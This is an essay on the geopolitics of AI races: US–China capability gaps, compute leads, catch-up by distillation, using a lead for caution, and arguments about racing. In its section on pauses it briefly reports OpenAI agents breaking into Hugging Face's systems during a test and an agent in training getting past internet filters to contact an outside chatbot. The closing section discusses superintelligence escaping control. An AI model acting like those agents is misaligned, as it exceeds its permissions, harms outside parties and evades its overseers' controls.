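Followers can use AI for research too. If everyone speeds up equally, a company that is six months behind stays six months behind, but those six months contain more progress. At twice the old pace they contain what used to be a year's worth, and at ten times they contain five years' worth, which would be a considerable advantage but might not be decisive.

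The leader would gain more if it crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration first, because for a while only its research would be speeding itself up. But a follower on the same path would cross the threshold some months later, or sooner if it could copy the leader. A lot therefore depends on how long leads last in practice and whether the leader can use a brief lead to hold others back. Forethought suggests that a company might buy up most of the world's AI compute, lobby for favourable regulation, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

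The leader's advantage also depends on what its AI is good at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help to produce things in the wider economy. AI can practise improving algorithms repeatedly because it is easy to check whether a new one is faster, but there is no such check for whether a diplomatic strategy is wise. Faster AI progress might therefore produce AI that is superb at AI research and only a little better at everything else. Its owner would have an enormous lead on some benchmarks but not much more power. Cunningham and colleagues think that progress could also spill over from narrow tasks to broad ones, though nobody knows how far.

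### Military power and nuclear retaliation

If the leader's AI is broadly capable, the most obvious way to turn it into power is to develop better weapons. Between nuclear powers, though, military superiority isn't decisive as long as the weaker side can retaliate after an attack. Countries protect that ability by making some of their weapons hard to find. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO members and Russia rely on submarines for this.

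In one scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so the next decade brings a century's worth of advances at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, the science of submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

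A submarine's metal hull causes a small magnetic disturbance that can reveal its position. Sensors made from superconductors are exceptionally good at detecting this disturbance, but existing superconductors need to be very cold, which makes the sensors difficult to use widely at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, so far without a confirmed breakthrough. AI could also pick out faint signals from background noise and combine readings from many kinds of sensor.

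An attacker would have to locate all of an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines at once and destroy them before any could fire, and do the same to its land-based missiles and bombers. If the enemy had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so it would be relying on untested estimates of its chances.

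The defender would adapt in the meantime. It could build decoys, move its weapons around more, or use AI to design better stealth materials, which Pruet and colleagues list as a possible advance. It could also prepare to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. For some time, AI seems more likely to make nuclear powers anxious about their deterrents than to give one of them a first strike it could trust. An actor that was decades ahead in every relevant technology, including missile defence, might be an exception.

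Armed forces are also slow to take up new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared them to someone at a feast whose jaw "is wired shut". An AI system could design a new sensor in an afternoon, but the navy would still have to test it, buy thousands, install them and train people to use them. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which need little new hardware.

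Superior planning might bring military and political power without new weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive to an opponent but backfire many steps later. A side whose AI can reliably plan further ahead can set traps that its opponent can't see. The same skill might help a government break up a hostile alliance or win a negotiation. This is the least certain route, because nobody has a good measure of how much advantage strategic skill gives one government over another. AI advice seems very unlikely to get Russia or China to give up its nuclear weapons, but small gains in many negotiations could add up.

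### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought describes how the country that leads in AI might become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing until it produced almost everything.

For example, suppose a country starts with 25 per cent of world output, about the American share, and AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1/3 and grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.262 each year. The country reaches half of world output when the ratio is 1, after ln 3 / ln 1.262 ≈ 4.7 years, and 90 per cent when the ratio is 9, after ln 27 / ln 1.262 ≈ 14 years.

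That calculation assumes nobody catches up. If the other countries learn to use the same technology after a delay and then also grow at 30 per cent, the leader's share stops rising.

| Delay before the rest of the world also grows by 30 per cent a year | Leader's share from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |

If other countries are only a year or two behind, the leader ends up richer but nowhere near dominant. Its share of world output could even fall back, since countries that copy can grow faster than the country they are copying, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

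Forethought's main argument is that a country with a larger economy could pull further ahead even without better technology. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth therefore speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant, which makes the growth rate proportional to output. If two closed economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year, the larger one has 86 per cent after fifteen years. Its output becomes infinite less than two years later, so the equation can only be a rough guide to a limited period.

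Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The outcome then depends on the size of the trading bloc, and a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the rest trades as one bloc. Forethought thinks AI might push the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share can't grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring it to 73 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

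The most serious objection is that other countries could copy American technology, and Forethought finds it fairly convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by selling their services abroad. AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving Germany with the robots and much of the know-how. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

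Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls. A small group that had seized power might also succeed, since it could ignore companies that wanted to sell the technology. Members of a bloc would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

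Growth of 30 per cent a year is itself a bold assumption. The economy would double every 2.6 years, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect powerful AI to speed up growth much. Even if AI designs a power station, someone still has to get permission, make the turbines and pour the concrete. Forethought estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, might double about once a year soon after AI matches people, and possibly much faster later.

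Forethought uses similar reasoning to ask whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital, it would need nine doublings to pass the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. It might have only nine months before a rival matched its AI, so its capital would have to double every month. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

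Economic dominance still wouldn't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea produces far less than 1 per cent of world output, and its nuclear weapons are one reason that nobody invades it. But a country with 90 per cent of world output could spend vastly more on missile defence than anyone else, and might eventually make a small arsenal useless. It could also make its lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a country far ahead of the rest could claim most of the solar system's resources before others could compete for them.

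### Would rivals have time to respond?

The economic route would take years and be visible to everyone. Rivals could respond by forming their own bloc, stealing the technology or going to war, though Forethought deliberately excludes military intervention from its analysis. Research inside a data centre is much harder to see. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI could make important discoveries with almost nothing visible from outside.

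They also compare gradual and sudden gains from AI. If the gains are gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate the leader's progress and would lose from a war. If AI would suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, the country that is behind has a stronger reason to attack beforehand. The leader would therefore gain that advantage only if its rivals don't see it coming, can't do enough damage to stop it, or are too afraid of the consequences to try.

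The closest historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949 and didn't lead to American domination of the world. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders also didn't want to fight the kind of preventive war that Bertrand Russell was willing to contemplate. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists built their own bomb with help from spies.

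Anyone who thinks a few years' lead in AI would be decisive has to explain why AI would differ from the atomic bomb. One possible reason is that AI can help to improve AI, whereas atomic bombs didn't help anyone design better bombs, so a four-year lead in AI might grow instead of running out. Another is that obedient AI systems might govern a defeated country, which bombs can't do. Occupying the Soviet Union would have taken millions of soldiers and officials, and American voters had just demanded that their troops come home.

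## How long would a lead in AI last, and what can a leader do with it?

A country can lead in AI by having the most capable models, having the most compute, or using AI the most in its economy and armed forces. These leads don't always go together. The United States is some months ahead of China in models and has many times as much compute, yet some American companies now depend on Chinese models for their daily work.

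### How far behind are China's best models?

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. They usually take the follower's latest model, find an older model from the leader that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases.

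Epoch AI (2026) does this with its Capabilities Index, and in May it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Scores for single models are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

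The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap twice as large. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

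In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of those benchmarks were not public.

On hacking alone, the gap looks smaller. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the longest network attack. DeepSeek's model did worse on that attack than an American model that was seven months older and hadn't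 been at the frontier even then, so the range of four to seven months understates how far behind DeepSeek's model was.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar conclusions. In October, Epoch AI used an index of hacking ability to measure GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*).

| Evaluator | Date in 2026 | Follower | What the tests cover | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
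| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models | Many abilities | 4 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many abilities | 8 |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Many abilities | 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the overall gap between the United States and China fall in the same range. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that China is six or seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says six and a half. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to copy American models.

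*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, claims instead that the performance gap has shrunk to a record low of about 3 per cent. Such a percentage depends heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points on one mathematics benchmark (97 to 100 per cent) and by 33 points on a private test of abstract reasoning (46 to 79).

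### What the measurements leave out

The apparent size of a lead depends on what one tests, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) says that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at hacking. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models found a way to run code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment did not estimate the gap in months.

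Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this could raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Other testing choices may distort the results unpredictably. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with a simple standard set-up, although developers train their models to work inside specialised coding tools.

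The most important omission is models that outsiders cannot test. CAISI's eight-month gap, for instance, is between publicly released models. Suppose an American company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its Chinese rival waits one month. If the public gap is six months, the real gap is nine. The error would go the other way if the Chinese company waited longer than the American one. Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead among the unsolved problems of a US national project, and secrecy makes it harder.

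A leader most needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The evaluators measure the backward-looking gap, and even if they measured it perfectly, the forward-looking gap could be different. If the follower is six months behind but advances half as fast as the leader did, it will need a year. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute, talent and help from AI the follower will have.

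### Leads in compute and adoption

The American lead in compute is much larger. 80,000 Hours puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's total. According to Segal, the United States had 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of linked AI chips) in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The two estimates have different dates and probably count different things, so they don't show that the lead has tripled. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

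If 16 times the compute gives a lead of only about six months, one reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If every step required twice as much, a leader with 16 times the compute would be four steps ahead, and would lose only one of those steps by giving up half its compute.

A compute advantage should still last longer than an advantage in models, because a follower can't download chips, though it can rent them abroad. Total compute is also a poor measure of how quickly a government could use it. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking the rate at which a country can run AI at a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with more chips could be slower to use them in a crisis than a rival whose data-centre operators already work closely with its army.

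Adoption is a separate contest, and price matters a lot in it. In a comparison published by El Financiero, Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked, but the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. OpenAI's budget model built the coffee site for $4.35, so American companies can compete on price when they want to.

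The United States is still far ahead in revenue and users. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the model's developer earns little from it, but the capability still spreads.

### How followers catch up

A follower can save time by letting the leader find out what works. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort.

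The best-known way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model, not a break-in, though American companies try to block the practice. Followers can also read published research, hire people who know how the leader works, or buy the same training tasks once they are cheaper. They benefit from falling costs too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier abilities reach models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card within a year. Training the first model of a given ability is expensive partly because the developer also pays for failed experiments.

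If someone stole a model's weights, the leader would immediately lose its advantage in that model. The thief would still need chips to run it at scale, and wouldn't necessarily know how to build the next one. Stealing the training methods might therefore be worth more in the long run.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if it couldn't follow the United States in these ways. This estimate is hypothetical, so it is much less certain than a test score. It suggests that perfect secrecy would roughly double the lead, and that China could still build powerful AI without copying.

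American companies have begun to close some of these routes. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American companies safeguard the public versions of their models, and a follower can't easily learn a skill from a model that refuses to show it.

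Chip controls work more slowly. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so controls that extend the lead now may shorten it later.

AI-driven research could lengthen leads further. Segal argues that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and development still takes huge amounts of energy and money, countries outside the leading group will never catch up. This argument is weaker for China, which already has frontier developers and a good deal of compute.

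### Would the lag stay the same as AI speeds up?

If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is four months ahead is ahead by a factor of 2. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is a factor of 2⁴ = 16. In general, the factor is 2 to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
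| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

"Capability" here could mean the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, or any other measure that grows by doubling. A factor of 16 on such a measure doesn't give anyone 16 times the military power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, based a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, on this kind of reasoning. He accepted that AI progress would be gradual, like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that a short lead might still be decisive. Many people had thought that one actor could dominate only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because gradual progress would always leave rivals close enough behind to resist.

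During the industrial era, an army with weapons thirty years ahead of its enemy's could often win easily. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would represent the same amount of change. If it were a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months would. Leads of that length are common in technology, so a company or country could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden breakthrough.

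The argument depends on the lag staying roughly constant in months while AI progress speeds up. One reply is that AI would speed up copying too. If doubling takes one month instead of four and the lag also falls from four months to one, the leader is still ahead by only a factor of 2. Kokotajlo's side can answer that the leader may stop publishing and selling its best work once that work becomes valuable enough, which would deprive followers of the main sources they copy from.

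Another reply is that the industrial comparison overstates what a technological lead can do. Britain industrialised decades before its European rivals and conquered a large part of the world, but it never ruled France or Russia. Weaker countries can also ally against the leader, and the lead may end before the leader's armed forces have absorbed the new technology.

AI would probably shorten some parts of a follower's lag more than others. It can help a follower reproduce an algorithm, and might cut that delay from months to days. It can't cut the time to build a chip factory nearly as much, at least until robots do most of the construction. So if AI research becomes very fast, the lead in ideas may shrink while the lead in compute stays at several years, and compute would then matter more to the outcome.

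The evidence so far slightly favours Kokotajlo's assumption. Interconnects, citing Epoch's index, puts the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. METR found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic about doubled over much the same period. If followers had sped up their copying in proportion, the lag should have halved, but it doesn't seem to have. However, the data are noisy, cover less than two years, and come from a time when AI did only part of the research.

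### Spending a lead on caution

A leader that is well ahead can stop to test a model or fix a safety problem and still be in front when it resumes. Amodei makes this argument in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible before slowing down.

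People draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the US lead over China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". ChinaTalk argues that a lead of six or seven months leaves more room to slow down than most people assume, because China's progress depends partly on American progress. If American companies accepted limits on compute or on the use of AI in research, they would lose much of their lead but probably not all of it.

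If they instead held each finished model back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime. ChinaTalk expects the real gap would hold steady or widen, although the gap between released models might appear to close. The delay would also keep the models from customers and from people who defend computer networks, and it wouldn't stop followers from stealing the unreleased weights.

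For a single company, the lead that matters is over its nearest rival, which may be in the same city and only weeks behind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for more capable models, had promised a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped that promise when it revised the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

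The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may set the pace. The objection is that the new policy requires the least of Anthropic when competition is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every company adopted the same rule in a close race, none would pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

OpenAI paused twice while competing closely with Anthropic. During a test in July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced in August. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

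In September an OpenAI agent in training got past internet filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

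The August pause lasted two weeks, about a fourteenth of a lead of six and a half months, so OpenAI may have lost little ground to China. It could have lost much more to Anthropic, and it paused anyway. Embarrassing incidents seem to have influenced the decision more than the size of OpenAI's lead did. The September pause had no fixed end, so it is a better test of how much ground a company will give up.

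Governments could have the opposite problem and never feel far enough ahead to use any of their lead. Some people in Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how large. Anyone who plans to use a lead for safety should be able to say how long it must be and what they would do with the time. Six months might be enough for testing to reveal a known kind of fault, but it would help much less if safety takes decades of research, as Barnett and Scher think it may.

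### Bargaining, resilience and agreement

A leader can also offer to give up part of its advantage in return for concessions. In a simple scenario from Pruet and colleagues, the country ahead can either race on or sign an agreement that keeps the two sides roughly equal. The offer is worth most to the follower while it expects to stay behind. If China expects to match an American model in six months anyway, it has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to that model.

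Even a short lead gives a government time to prepare. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as the time network defenders have to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Part of that time has already passed. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a government gains more from fixing software faster, improving protection against biological attacks and using AI more widely in its own institutions than from extending its lead by another month. People who expect short leads also tend to be more interested in agreements, because neither side can count on staying ahead.

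That conclusion holds only if a short lead is also a small one. If capability doubled every month, a country four months ahead would have a huge advantage that it expected to lose by the end of the year, so it would be tempted to use it at once. Four months is also very little time to negotiate a treaty, so governments that take this possibility seriously would have to prepare the terms before anyone had such a lead.

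## Does trying to win the race make a good outcome more likely?

A country that tries to build powerful AI first may speed up its rivals, frighten them, or take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Mateusz, writing at Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that people often conflate. The first three are that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, and that the United States can achieve it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The fourth is that trying is still the best option after accounting for how everyone else would react. Policy depends on the fourth claim, which a person can reject while accepting the other three.

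### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the starkest case for trying to win the race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027, with superintelligence soon after.

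Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to get through decades of military research in a few years, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this would give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves explosively.

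Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator would do with such a lead. Past dictatorships were never permanent, partly because soldiers and police could turn against the ruler, which obedient robots wouldn't do. This part of his argument doesn't require Americans to be wiser than anyone else. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he wants a free society to win because it can still correct its mistakes.

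He also expects China to compete hard once its leaders understand the stakes. China can make adequate chips, it added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms. He doesn't think a treaty would hold. Any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realise that a few months' delay might leave it behind for good, so each side would expect the other to cheat.

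The main source of safety is then a lead over rivals. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it could control its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would have no time for such a pause. Afterwards the leader could offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI and enforce safety rules, as the United States did with nuclear technology.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" that depends less on force. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, perhaps only temporarily, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supports the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated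 and eventually do better by taking the same deal.

Amodei has since written more about the dangers of his own side's power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he doubted whether our social and political systems are mature enough for what is coming, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. Amodei's September essay on pacing AI also kept the lead central to the plan.

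Both plans depend on governments doing their part. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected a serious security response, but there have instead been commercial deals and looser export controls. If the US government won't protect the lead, racing still brings the risks of a close contest without the safety margin that was supposed to justify them.

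### Could a faster race be safer?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the worst risk comes before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got.

Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and makes its neighbours feel less safe. They can't tell whether the new weapons are for defence, so they assume the worst and arm too. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was deeply unsure of the other. AI makes this uncertainty worse because nobody can count algorithms from a satellite the way they count missiles. Getting through the uncertain period faster would leave fewer chances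 for a fatal misjudgement.

Kreps also hopes that AGI will calm crises. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or where sanctions might lead. States would build their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them, so that their forecasts started to converge.

This is hardly an argument for winning the race. Kreps wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon, and she assumes that rivals can see roughly how each other's projects are going. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, going faster could shorten decades of suspicion by several years, which might well make war less likely. If AGI is only a year or two away, going faster can shorten the period of suspicion much less, and it mostly takes away time for testing and diplomacy.

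Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that developers used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better safety processes explain part of the change, but he thinks competition explains some of it too.

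Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed, partly because competition tends to destroy the openness her argument depends on. For example, Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published assessment. A fast race may also never produce the clarity she hopes for. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the rivalry into phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI's arrival.

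### What the winner has to get right

Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US national project and consider some of them very difficult. For each challenge, the table adds one obvious response and the trouble that response would cause elsewhere.

| Challenge | One way to meet it | What that makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead over other countries | Restrict chips and lock down research | Avoiding war, because rivals fear falling behind for good |
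| Keep advanced AI from terrorists | Give very few people access | Preventing a power grab |
| Avoid war | Show rivals what the project is doing | Keeping the lead, because they may learn from it |
| Overcome limits in hardware or software | Build much larger data centres | Protecting the project from attack |
| Avoid misaligned AI | Slow down and test | Keeping the lead |
| Turn the lead into a decisive advantage | Give AI military tasks quickly | Keeping control of the AI |
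| Avoid governance failures such as a power grab | Let legislators and courts inspect the project | Keeping secrets, and so the lead |

Avoiding misaligned AI and avoiding war look hardest. The obvious way to reduce each risk means giving up some of the lead, and failure at either could be irreversible. Turning the lead into a decisive advantage over a nuclear power may be just as hard, but failing would leave the world roughly as it was. Hardware limits seem the least worrying, since a project that hit one would fall short of its goals but harm nobody.

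To have a 50 per cent chance of meeting all seven challenges, the project would need an average chance of about 91 per cent on each, given success on the others. Supporters of racing can reply that every alternative also has several challenges to meet. A halt, for example, needs agreement, inspection and enforcement to work for years.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises behind such a project and argues that they make it a bad idea. The argument needs only two premises: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and know what superintelligence could do.

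If China's leaders know that an American superintelligence could disarm them, they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for them as losing the race. They might gamble, though, that a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China hasn't noticed what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
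- The United States keeps its progress secret. That would be very hard, because a project of this size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to be careful.

If China can steal American AI research, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has a stronger reason to attack.

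*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives a reason to doubt that fear would lead to war. It argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without using nuclear weapons. A rational government that could do only limited damage might decide that a strike wasn't worth the risk.

Leaders can also act on mistaken beliefs. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't make a reliable first strike against a nuclear power possible. But his fellow contributor Karl Mueller points out that what leaders believe matters more for stability than what the technology can do. So the race could cause a war over a decisive advantage even if that advantage is an illusion. This possibility weakens the case for trying to win, because a country could be risking war for an advantage it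 can't gain.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the risk is higher if the racers' premises are true. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. To be decisive, it would also have to beat every other AI system, including those of rivals only slightly behind. That would probably take a rapid burst of improvement, during which control methods that worked a month earlier might fail on the next system. Competition would also push each side to put its effort into capability rather than control.

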